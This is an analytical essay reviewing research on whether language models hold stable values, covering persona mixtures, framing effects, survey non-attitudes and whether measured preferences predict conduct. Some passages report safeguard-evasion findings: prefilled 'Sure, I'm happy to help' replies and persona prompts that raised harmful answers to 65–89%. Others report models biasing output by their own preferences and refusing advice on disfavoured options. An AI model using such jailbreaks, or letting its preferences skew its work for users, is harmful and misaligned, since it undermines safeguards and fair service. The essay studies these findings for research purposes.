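A preference learned in post-training had therefore affected text in which the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have acquired the preference, it may predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to the other characters. Under each explanation, the characters are less separate than a simple mixture implies. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) examines this overlap directly by fitting separate utilities for each persona and testing whether one internal measure works for them all.

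### The mixture formula and its signature

The persona account becomes easier to test when we write it as a weighted sum. In a context c, the probability that the model says "yes" is

P(yes | c) = w₁(c)p₁ + w₂(c)p₂ + … + wₙ(c)pₙ

Here pₖ is the probability that persona k says "yes", and wₖ(c) is the probability that persona k is answering. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the context, while each persona's tendencies stay the same. *R²A* (2026) similarly divides a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and realising it, and notes that these need not be separate parts of the model.

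Suppose one persona answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and another answers "yes" 10% of the time. If one wording gives them weights of 70% and 30%, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. If another wording reverses the weights, the probability falls to 34%. The model's usual answer changes from "yes" to "no", although both personas are as consistent as before.

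A flip on a single question could come from a mixture of personas or from noise, so we have to compare answers to different questions to tell them apart. Suppose two personas are equally likely and each lasts for a whole conversation. On each of two related questions, the first has a 90% chance of saying "yes" and the second has a 10% chance. Within a conversation, either persona gives matching answers with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If we ask the two questions in separate conversations, the personas are drawn independently. Each answer is then "yes" half the time regardless of the other, so the answers match 50% of the time.

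The result is the same if no persona is fixed in advance. If the model starts with equal weights and answers "yes", that answer is evidence for the first persona, whose weight rises to 90%. The probability of a second "yes" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

The table compares this with other processes that could produce the answers.

| What produces the answers | Match within a conversation | Match across conversations |
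|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely personas, one per conversation | 82% | 50% |
| Independent noise, with "yes" half the time | 50% | 50% |
| A stable preference for "yes", expressed 80% of the time | 68% | 68% |
| The same persona in every conversation, saying "yes" 90% of the time | 82% | 82% |
| Two equally likely personas, drawn afresh for every question | 50% | 50% |

A high rate of matching is therefore not enough, because a stable preference also produces it. The signature of a mixture is that answers match more often within conversations than across them. For two personas that say "yes" to both questions with probabilities p and q, and have weights w and 1 − w, the gap is

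gap = 2w(1 − w)(p − q)²

In the example, the gap is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8², or 32 percentage points. If one persona answers in 90% of conversations, as a dominant Assistant might, the gap shrinks to about 12 points. It also shrinks if the personas' probabilities are closer to 50%. With equal weights and probabilities of 70% and 30%, it is only 8 points, and a study would need many conversations to detect it.

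### Telling a persona from self-consistency

A gap could also appear because the model avoids contradicting what it has already written. Marks and colleagues note that models sometimes go to great lengths to stay consistent with themselves. A well-known way to get a harmful answer is to write the start of the model's reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help", and let the model continue. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), Llama 3.1 gave different answers to some repeated questions depending on the earlier conversation, and generally did so more often when that conversation stayed on one topic. This result doesn't show whether the earlier conversation changed the answers by selecting a character.

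*SCBO* (2026) gives models survey questions in batches and treats this influence as an advantage, because later answers can draw on earlier ones and reproduce the correlations found in people. The same influence confounds tests of the persona account. The two explanations are hard to separate because the model's own answers are part of its evidence about who is speaking, but they make different predictions if the questions and conversations are set up carefully.

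One simple control is to word half of the questions so that the same persona would answer "no", so that repeating "yes" will not look like a coherent character. Another is to use questions that have no logical connection. Someone who has opposed the death penalty can take either side on farm subsidies without contradicting themselves, so a link between those answers would suggest that the model has inferred a type of person.

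A stronger control would keep the model from seeing its earlier answers. Researchers could write many different conversation openings, such as a chat about chess or a request to edit a sermon, and make several copies of each. They would then ask one question per copy, so the model sees the opening but none of its other answers. If the opening affects which persona responds, answers from copies of the same opening should still correlate.

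Suppose half of the openings give the first persona a weight of 90% and the other half give it 10%. The chance of a "yes" is then 82% after some openings and 18% after others. Two answers that follow the same opening match with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%, compared with 50% for answers that follow different openings chosen at random. Self-consistency cannot produce this difference, because the model has no earlier answer to be consistent with. The persona account could still be true if the difference did not appear, because the opening might leave all the characters possible until the first answer, as in twenty questions.

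No published study appears to have looked for this signature in models without an assigned persona, although the tools to do so exist. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that can put each question in a new conversation, ask the questions in turn within one conversation, or ask them all at once. The nearest experiments assigned personas to the models. *PICon* (2026) asked persona chatbots the same basic questions again in a new session, and average consistency ranged from 0.31 to 0.92 across systems. In *Stable Personas* (2026), differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

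Both studies measure whether a described character reappears in a new conversation. A detailed description should give one persona nearly all the weight in every conversation, so even a model that is only a mixture of characters would give stable answers in these studies.

### Personas that are too coherent

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and asked the models to answer as those people. Across three model families and three US surveys, the simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as the real respondents' opinions. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the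 real ones.

Self-consistency cannot explain the results for the two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma. The researchers read their answers one question at a time, so neither model could see its other answers, yet a short description still moved many answers together. The highest figure, 4.6, is for GPT-6.1-Sol, which answered all the questions in a single call, so its earlier answers may have added to the correlation.

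Bang and colleagues supplied the personas and compared them with one another, so we cannot infer that a model without a persona switches between such characters. A model that can play a convincing Republican and a convincing Democrat may still answer consistently when it is not asked to play anyone. The results do suggest that if unprompted models drifted between partisan characters like these, their opinions on unrelated issues would vary together from one conversation to the next, probably strongly enough to detect.

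The study also shows that a weak correlation can be misleading, because raising the randomness of the output or adding a backstory made the personas look more human mainly by making each one less consistent. With these changes, Qwen's repeated answers were 33–59% as reliable as people's answers over ten days. Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona a level of political engagement, a set of value priorities and some fixed disagreements with its party. They also adjusted the answer probabilities for consistency and to match overall survey totals. In one of the surveys, Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues were then 1.10 times the human level, and its reliability was 95% of the human level. The excess coherence of simpler personas therefore reflects how the researchers prompted the models and read their answers, rather than a fixed property of the models.

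### Whether the Assistant itself is stable

If post-training made the Assistant answer every time, and the Assistant had firm values, the mixture would reduce to a single respondent with stable values. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined the first condition in *The Assistant Axis* by recording the internal activations of three open-weight models playing 275 roles. In all three models, the main difference between the roles' activations was roughly how much each role resembled the default Assistant, with evaluators and consultants near the Assistant's end of the range and bards and ghosts towards the other.

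Lu and colleagues then followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though no one had told them to play a role. The researchers concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

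Drift can affect the values a model expresses. The models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of harmful questions with no special prompt, and to 65–89% with prompts that assigned them a suitable persona. Telling a model to be an extremist gives it a reason to answer differently, so it is not framing. A further experiment is better evidence that the persona itself matters. When the researchers kept the models' activations within a normal range on the Assistant's side, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% with no loss of ability on standard tests.

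It is less clear that drift explains reversals on ordinary value questions. The conversations that caused drift involved emotional disclosures or persistent challenges about the model's nature, which are much stronger influences than a changed verb in a question. Questionnaire items might well leave a model within the Assistant's usual range of behavior. Lu and colleagues also studied fairly old models, and more recent post-training may make the Assistant character more stable.

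One of their findings suggests that a within-conversation signature may be hard to find. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the Assistant axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message largely determines the persona, a model could change characters between two questions in the same conversation. In the earlier example, if the persona persisted from one question to the next half the time and was otherwise redrawn, answers within a conversation would match 66% of the time instead of 82%. If the persona never persisted, the mixture would be indistinguishable from noise.

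Training can make a character more persistent. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character and trained the small models to imitate a larger model playing the part. The small models were then trained further on their own reflections and on conversations with themselves.

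To see what had changed, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, and had another model judge from its replies which one it had chosen. Repeating this with about 150 traits produced a ranking of each model's preferences. Before training, the average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44. After they had all learned the loving character, it was 0.87. The models also kept their trained characters better than prompted ones when users told them to stop role-playing and be themselves.

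Another of their tests could help control for self-consistency. They had the original model write the first reply in a conversation and the retrained model write the second, so that the earlier text was out of character. A classifier still identified the trained character in the second reply, with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.95 (1 is perfect), so the retrained model was not simply continuing the style of the earlier text. A study of values could similarly replace a model's first answer with the opposite one and check whether its opinions on other subjects change to match.

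But a persistent character does not necessarily have stable values. Many of the traits that Maiya and colleagues measured describe manner, such as being formal or supportive, and a model could be consistently gentle while its position on euthanasia changes. Ten sentences about a loving assistant may settle whether it should mock a grieving user, but they are unlikely to settle whether tariffs should rise. The wording of a question about tariffs could therefore decide the answer even if the same character replies every time.

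## Answers constructed on the spot, in models and in people

If a model's answer about tariffs depends on how the question is worded, even when the same character replies every time, the model may have no view on tariffs. The no-values account extends this to value questions in general, on the grounds that a model constructs each answer anew. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether people also construct their answers to opinion polls on the spot, and their dispute shows how hard it is to infer from unstable answers that someone lacks values.

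### The no-values account at its strongest

Mazeika and colleagues' results count against the crudest version of the account, that the answers are arbitrary. A stronger version starts from the fact that a model has learned many reasons for and against almost anything people disagree about. The prompt affects which of these reasons influence the answer, and their balance determines it. The reasons may be stable, but the model has no ranking of the options until someone asks for one.

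Suppose, for example, that a model's answer follows the majority of five reasons. Normally all five are drawn at random from the reasons it has learned. Some wordings guarantee that one of the five favours a particular side, but the other four are still random. The table shows how often the model answers "yes".

| Share of learned reasons that favour "yes" | Wording adds a reason for "yes" | Wording adds nothing | Wording adds a reason for "no" |
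|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| 60% | 82% | 68% | 48% |
| 75% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% |

A single reason can reverse the model's usual answer when the learned reasons are fairly evenly divided, but the wording hardly matters when 90% of them favour one side. This could explain why Llama 3 was consistent on women's rights but not on euthanasia, even if it had no stored preference about either. Consistent answers therefore don't refute the no-values account. Averaging answers across wordings doesn't refute it either, because the average depends on which wordings the researcher picked, and on this account no wording is a neutral baseline.

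The no-values account is most distinctive, and most plausible, on contested questions. It is harder to defend where the reasons strongly favor one side. A model that gives the same answer at least 95% of the time, across many related questions and regardless of wording, has a reliable tendency, which interpretationists and dispositionalists would probably call a value. Only someone who requires a single internal state behind the choices could still deny that it is one.

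### Three tests of cultural values

Khan and colleagues produced some of the best-known evidence for this account, although their question was narrower. Researchers often give a language model a survey, compare its answers with those of people in various countries, and conclude that the model shares one culture's values more than another's. This assumes that the result would hold if the format changed (stability), that agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others (extrapolability), and that a prompt can make a model answer as a member of a given culture would (steerability). Khan and colleagues tested all three assumptions on five models current in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

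Khan and colleagues tested stability by asking models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changing only the format. They listed the options either from most to least or from least to most, and had the model reply with either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. But their formula measures the change in the average answer over all the questions, where random changes would mostly cancel. A shift in that average therefore suggests a response bias, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. The result supports the measurement account at least as much as the no-values account.

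They also looked for values in the models' decisions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models judged 600 of these pairs. Asking the models to give reasons before their ratings had the largest effects, but the effect size was 0.770 for letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook and only 0.015 for letters that differed in attitude to hierarchy. Changing the number of points on the rating scale never had an effect above 0.088. Telling the models that they were a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also had an effect for some values.

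Some of these changes are not clearly framing effects. A career coach may have good reasons to prefer a different letter than a hiring manager would. A model that reasons first may also be correcting a hasty answer, since reasoning reduced some response biases in Huang's study.

To test extrapolability, the researchers had the models complete a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. This is a good reason not to call a model "Western" based on its individualism alone. But survey data from real people in the same countries gave the same result, and the models' groupings were slightly easier to recover than the human ones. The test therefore gives no reason to think that models are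 less coherent than people.

In the steerability test, the models answered as if they were people from 15 different countries. On average, the distance between their answers and the human answers was 6.14 times the distance between the answers of different countries. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94, so much of the failure came from the original prompt.

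Even the lower figure may be unfair to the models, because national results average out the differences between individuals. If half of all French people and half of all Germans agree with a statement, the two national averages are identical, but every individual is far from both. Both a French person and a model that imitated that person perfectly would fail this test.

### What a neutral option changes

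Khan and colleagues also showed that leaving a neutral option off a rating scale can create an apparent value. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality when it had to choose between them. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, pairing every country with every other in both orders. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others, much as in the earlier study. When the scale had a fifth point meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons.

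The researchers infer that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". The word "largely" is important because something about the countries did influence the forced answers. If GPT-4o had been indifferent, its forced choices should have depended on things like order, which the researchers balanced, so the countries should have received similar scores. GPT-4o might hold that all lives are equally valuable, and say so when the options allow it, but still have associations with particular countries that affect its answers when it is forced to choose. Or it might have a weak preference that the neutral option conceals. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but it does show that a ranking from forced choices is a poor guide to what the model would say if it could decline to rank.

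Because of this sensitivity, a researcher who tried several formats and cultural dimensions, then published the combination that fitted best, could deliberately or accidentally make a model appear to share the values of quite different cultures. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and invite others to try to break their results.

Stephen Casper, one of the three authors, drew a much broader conclusion in an interview with TechCrunch. According to MIT News, he said that models do not have a stable, coherent set of beliefs and preferences and are "imitators deep down who do all sorts of confabulation". The experiments support the first claim for the cultural attitudes they covered, but they do not establish that imitation and confabulation produce the answers. The researchers did not examine any model's internal activations, and a biased questionnaire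 or a noisy preference could have produced many of the same shifts.

Imitation would not imply instability, because an imitator could play the same character every time. Casper's remark fits the persona account about as well as the no-values account. The paper's claims are more cautious than the remark. It says that the three assumptions may hold in particular circumstances and that surveys of models are not fundamentally invalid.

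### Counting contradictions in moral reasoning

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for instability in written moral reasoning rather than ratings. They wrote four scenarios, including one in which you lie to your mother, who has dementia, about her husband's death. For each scenario they wrote three prompts that appealed to duties, three to consequences and three to virtues. Three open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters answered all 36 prompts. The researchers translated the 108 responses into formal logic, with help from Gemini, and checked each set of three responses for conflicts.

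Their headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from one scenario under one moral theory, the dementia case under duties, where 7 of 9 pairs of responses conflicted. Across the whole study, the results add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. The researchers collected one response per prompt, so we can't compare this with how often the models would have contradicted themselves if given the same prompt twice.

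Many of the prompts also differed in more than framing. One question was whether it is morally correct to lie to your mother, given that lying to her violates a universal duty. Another was whether it is morally correct to tell her the truth, given that this puts a rule above your duty to protect her. These questions are about opposite actions and include different reasons, so a thoughtful person might well stress different things in reply.

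Some of the conflicts are also probably not contradictions. In the worked example for this scenario, Llama 3.1 first wrote that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and later that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two criteria do not mean the same thing. But someone can accept both criteria, and Llama was sympathetic to the lie in both replies. To contradict itself, it would have had to endorse something in one reply and reject it in the other. The study is weak evidence for the no-values account, though it shows how hard it is to define inconsistency when models answer in their own words.

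### Non-attitudes

People also give inconsistent answers. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), analysed a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. Ordinary changes of mind did not explain this, because answers four years apart were as closely related as answers two years apart.

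Converse proposed that some people have a firm opinion on an issue and never change it, while the rest have no opinion and choose an answer more or less at random. Later writers call these random answers non-attitudes. If a share *s* of people have firm opinions and the others toss a coin, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this equal to 65% gives s = 30%, so on a typical question about 70% of people would have no opinion. Converse found that this model fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, almost perfectly, but fitted the other questions less well.

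Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, gives other evidence that people invent opinions. Offering "don't know" as an explicit option typically raised its share of answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. GPT-4o similarly chose "no preference" when it was offered, but did so 100% of the time, while far fewer people chose "don't know". In one survey that Smith describes, between 62% and 83% of people who did not know a basic fact about an issue still gave an opinion on it. Smith also criticises the concept of a non-attitude because it can cover both a guess by someone who has never heard of the issue and an honest view formed on hearing the question, which are very different.

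### Blaming the questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same survey and reached almost the opposite conclusion, attributing nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions. A person's answer may change while their attitude stays the same if their true position falls between two options or the question could mean several things.

We can correct for this if we know the reliability of a question, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in people's true attitudes. If the reliability is the same in both interviews and the errors are unrelated, then

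observed correlation = true stability × reliability

Suppose the answers in two interviews correlate at 0.4 and the question has a reliability of 0.5. The true stability is then 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so attitudes that looked changeable are fairly firm.

The estimate of stability depends on the reliability, and one common way to estimate reliability uses a third interview. Real changes of opinion accumulate over time, but measurement error does not. If R is the reliability and s is the true stability over one interval, the correlation between neighbouring interviews is Rs, and the correlation between the first and third is Rs². Squaring the first correlation and dividing by the second gives R. If the correlations are 0.4 and 0.32, R is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

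In Converse's data, however, the longer interval did not lower the correlation. If all three correlations are 0.4, R is 0.16/0.4, or 0.4, and the true stability is 0.4/0.4, or 1. The correction implies that nobody's attitude changed. Yet a population in which 40% of people have fixed opinions and 60% toss a coin would also produce three correlations of 0.4 on an evenly divided question. The correction would still give a stability of 1, even though most people had no attitude, because it treats all short-lived variation as measurement error.

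More interviews help less than one might expect. The table compares Converse's two groups with a public in which everyone has a fixed preference and expresses it 77% of the time.

| Population | Same side twice | Same side three times | Same side four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% have fixed opinions, 70% toss a coin | 65% | 47.5% | 38.8% |
| Everyone has a fixed preference and expresses it 77% of the time | 65% | 47.5% | 36.1% |

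With two-sided questions, the two populations are indistinguishable until the fourth interview, and then they differ by less than 3 percentage points. Anyone who repeats questions to a model to decide between the no-values account and the hidden-preference account faces the same problem.

It is better to keep the question the same and compare respondents, since a vague question should make everyone's answers less stable. Converse found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers on it than other people did. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019), made a similar comparison using four economic questions from a US survey in 1972 and 1976. They averaged each person's four answers to reduce measurement error. Among people who knew where the presidential candidates stood on all four issues,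 the correlation between the 1972 and 1976 averages was 0.88. Among those who knew none of the candidates' positions, it was 0.36.

On most issues, people who knew their party's position but disagreed with it also had unstable views. This is evidence against the objection that informed people give more stable answers simply because they find the questions clearer. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They also note that studies with four interviews tend to support Converse over the measurement-error view.

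### Sampling from mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed that most people have reasons to favour either side of most issues. When asked a question, they average over the reasons that happen to come to mind, which are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently. This theory rejects both the idea that people who give unstable answers have no opinion and the idea that they have one true opinion. The earlier calculation with five reasons is a simple version of it.

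One teacher told interviewers that the government should spend more because education was in crisis. A month later, the same teacher favoured spending cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention education. Both answers may have been sincere. Zaller and Feldman also describe a man named Vincent Sartori, from another researcher's interviews, who could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He wanted more equality but was angry at people who refused to work.

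To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a survey that asked several hundred people about jobs, public services and aid to Black Americans, in two interviews a month apart. Half had to discuss each issue before answering, and roughly 75% of them mentioned conflicting reasons or expressed some ambivalence. The other half explained their answers afterwards. These explanations had an average correlation of about 0.70 with the answers in the same interview, compared with about 0.40 for reasons given beforehand. The higher figure may partly reflect people justifying what they had just said, and Zaller and Feldman do not claim that the correlations prove the reasons caused the answers.

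The theory can also explain why question order affects answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans would have allowed communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the figure was 73%. The earlier question presumably made respondents think more about fairness. But such effects do not always occur. In Zaller (1990), *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, changing a question's frame altered the pattern of support in two of four issue areas.

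### Where the comparison with models fails

Converse's theory resembles the no-values account, applied one question at a time. But people with non-attitudes answer roughly at random, whereas models often respond the same way each time to a given change in wording, such as "view" instead of "thoughts".

Achen attributed unstable answers to the questions, as the measurement account does, and looked for a fixed attitude behind the noise, as the hidden-preference account does. His theory requires errors on different occasions to be unrelated. If a model always favours the second option, it makes the same error every time, and the correction would count that error as part of a very stable attitude. Achen had some evidence that his respondents were not simply agreeing with everything. Giving liberal answers to both civil rights questions meant agreeing with one and disagreeing with the other, and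 the answers to these two questions were still among the most closely related. Language models did badly on a similar check in Meyer and colleagues' study.

Zaller and Feldman's theory is the closest match to the strongest form of the no-values account. The considerations that come to a person's mind change between interviews because of news, conversations and mood. But a model's weights are the same in every conversation, so only the prompt and the random choice of words can change its answer. The model can't have changed its mind between two conversations, a possibility that political scientists have to consider with people. A person's considerations also come from one life, whereas a model's come from the writing of millions of people. If a prompt brings out one kind of writer's considerations together, the result is the mixture of characters that the persona account describes.

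Another difference is that a model's description of its own ambivalence may be a poor guide to its choices. Harvard Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* describes a study in which leading models reported feeling conflicted about difficult ethical trade-offs but then chose decisively. Their choices revealed what the centre calls a "hidden value hierarchy". If the models make the same choices when the dilemmas are reworded, that would be evidence against the no-values account, and their reports of conflict would be little more than a manner of speaking.

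### Constructed preferences and moral intuitions

Psychologists have found similar effects in choices with clear stakes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22% of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it.

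Paul Slovic's review *The Construction of Preference* (1995) concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the method of asking helps determine the result. For example, people who choose between two bets often take the one they are more likely to win, but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Setting a price draws their attention to the amounts of money. Khan and colleagues found a close parallel in models, which judged some cover letters differently in pairs than one at a time.

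A preference constructed on the spot can still draw on stable ones. Everyone who saw Tversky and Kahneman's problem presumably wanted fewer deaths. That preference was stable, but it did not favor either option because both had the same expected number of deaths, so the wording could influence the answer.

Philosophers disagree about whether such effects make moral intuitions unreliable. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008) that we should not trust moral intuitions without independent support, because wording and order affect them. Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) that this follows only if framing is likely enough to change a given judgement. She concluded from the published experiments that framing changes moral intuitions less often than his argument requires.

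Their dispute is about whether intuitions are a good guide to what is right, not whether people have values. Someone could have firm values and still misjudge cases. But Demaree-Cotton's point about frequency also applies to models. A difference between two groups can be statistically significant even if framing changes few people's minds. If 60% of one group approve of an action and 45% of another group approve of it under different wording, perhaps only 15% of people would have answered differently. Group averages don't reveal the exact share, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With a model, researchers can ask both versions in separate conversations and count how often the answer changes. That rate is therefore not comparable with the difference between two groups of people.

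### The parity argument

These findings suggest an objection to the argument from framing instability. People also give unstable answers, yet they have some stable values, so unstable answers alone don't show that models lack stable values.

A sceptic could accept that people lack stable values too. Zaller and Feldman come close to this when they deny that most people have true attitudes on the specific questions in surveys, but they deny only that people have ready-made opinions at that level of detail. Vincent Sartori was torn over guaranteed incomes because he cared about both equality and work. A model could similarly reverse its answers about the repairman because it has stable concerns for both the daughter's life and other people's property. To show this, researchers would need to find the same two concerns influencing its answers to other questions.

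The sceptic could more plausibly deny that models' instability is comparable to people's. In Meyer and colleagues' study, response bias explained far more of the differences between models than of the differences between people. This contrast is real, and it suggests that questionnaires work worse for models, which is consistent with the measurement account, but it doesn't show that models have no values.

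The best reply is that we have evidence about people besides their survey answers. A man may contradict himself in a survey about family duties and still spend ten years caring for his father. Some attitudes are also stable in surveys. Freeder and colleagues cite correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between people's party loyalties in successive interviews. Kinder (2006) argues in *Belief systems today* that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes.

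The same instability can justify different conclusions, depending on what else we know about the respondent. Suppose unstable answers are three times as likely from someone who lacks a value as from someone who has it. If a woman's conduct already puts the odds that she values honesty at 50 to 1, inconsistent answers to a questionnaire lower them only to about 17 to 1. If we know nothing else about a model and start with even odds, the same inconsistency makes it 3 to 1 that the model lacks the value.

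The parity argument therefore refutes the claim that framing instability proves values are missing. It does not show that models have values, and the evidence we have only about people still doesn't count in models' favour. We don't always have that evidence about people either. Most of us never give anything up for a position on housing and electric power, and on questions like that, unstable answers may be good evidence that a person has no settled view.

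Memory is part of the difference. People can notice when they contradict themselves and decide which statement to take back, and others can hold them to their promises. A model in a new conversation usually has no record of what it said in the last one. But having values can't require memory, because someone with severe amnesia can still be reliably kind.

People's actions are good evidence of their preferences when they give up something else they want in order to act. This kind of evidence is harder to replace when studying models. When a model refuses a harmful request, it is often unclear what it has given up, so a test of whether preferences motivate models has to include something the model would otherwise choose.

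## Whether measured preferences carry over to conduct

A value should guide what a model does as well as what it says. Observing conduct also helps check measured preferences, because an artefact of one answer format, such as a habit of picking the second option on a questionnaire, should not affect how well the model does a different task, such as writing an essay.

Agreement between two methods is good evidence of a value only if the methods have different sources of error. If half of the variation in each of two measures comes from a value and the other half from unrelated errors, the measures will have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation will be the same if the models don't differ in the value and the first half comes instead from a bias that both measures share. A questionnaire and an essay probably share fewer biases than two questionnaires do, so agreement between them is stronger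 evidence.

Disagreement between a model's questionnaire answers and its conduct is harder to interpret. The questionnaire may measure the value badly, the model may be wrong about its own tendencies, or there may be no value to measure. It helps to check whether the conduct is consistent, because a model that acts consistently has a stable tendency, whatever it reports about itself.

### Writing for a preferred outcome

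Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (also described in a post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*), tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of various nationalities, saving animals or enacting policies. They fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Most rankings were unsurprising, such as elephants above cockroaches, but the models also ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

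Each model then entered a writing competition with a persuasive essay, a grant abstract, a technical incident report or a translation from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the entry won. The outcome came from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged the entries in pairs, in both orders, without seeing the outcomes.

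The researchers collected 8,400 such pairs. More than half ended in ties, and in the rest the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time on average (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The table compares this with three other changes to the prompt. Each figure is the win rate of the first version named, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
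|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Exhortation to try hard against none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

Urging models to do well reliably improved their writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the prospect of a preferred outcome did so in none. The win rate did not detectably change as the gap in utility between the two outcomes grew (slope 0.0040, 95% interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

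The partial exception was the tenth of pairs with the widest preference gaps, where entries for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* traces this to the policies, where the models seem to have written worse when winning would fund a policy they ranked near the bottom, such as a total ban on abortion. Preferred policies did not improve the writing, so any effect of preferences on the models' work may be limited to dislikes.

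### Whether the prize should have mattered

One commenter on the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes changed the writing even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point is weaker than it looks, because one of the outcomes was research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, and training against harmful requests might change how a model responds to such text whether or not it believes the sponsor is real. The written reasoning is better evidence, but a model can doubt a scenario without writing the doubt down.

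Exhortation improved the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. Exhorted entries easily beat unexhorted ones, whereas entries for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with the same unexhorted entries. But the exhortation may have worked as an instruction. It told the model not to produce a "merely adequate" essay, and the resulting essays were about 17 words longer and the incident reports about 66 words longer. The exhorted entries' wins show that the judges could detect a difference in quality, but not that any reward could have produced one.

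A model might also have good reason to ignore the prize. We would not want a translator to do worse work for clients whose favourite charities she dislikes, and developers train assistants to help every user well. An assistant that followed instructions, helped every user well and was reluctant to assist with serious harm would produce roughly the pattern in the table. If this explains the results, the null result reflects a value that the choices between outcomes did not measure. Zhou and Ackerman had no human comparison group, so we don't know whether human writers would try harder for pandas than for cockroaches.

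If this explanation is right, preferences should show up in conduct where an assistant has no duty to treat the options alike, and there is some evidence that they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) ranked 72 possible donation recipients by each of five frontier models' preferences. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should support. The rank correlation between the models' preferences and their advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. The correlation between their preferences and how they divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients was between 0.80 and 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

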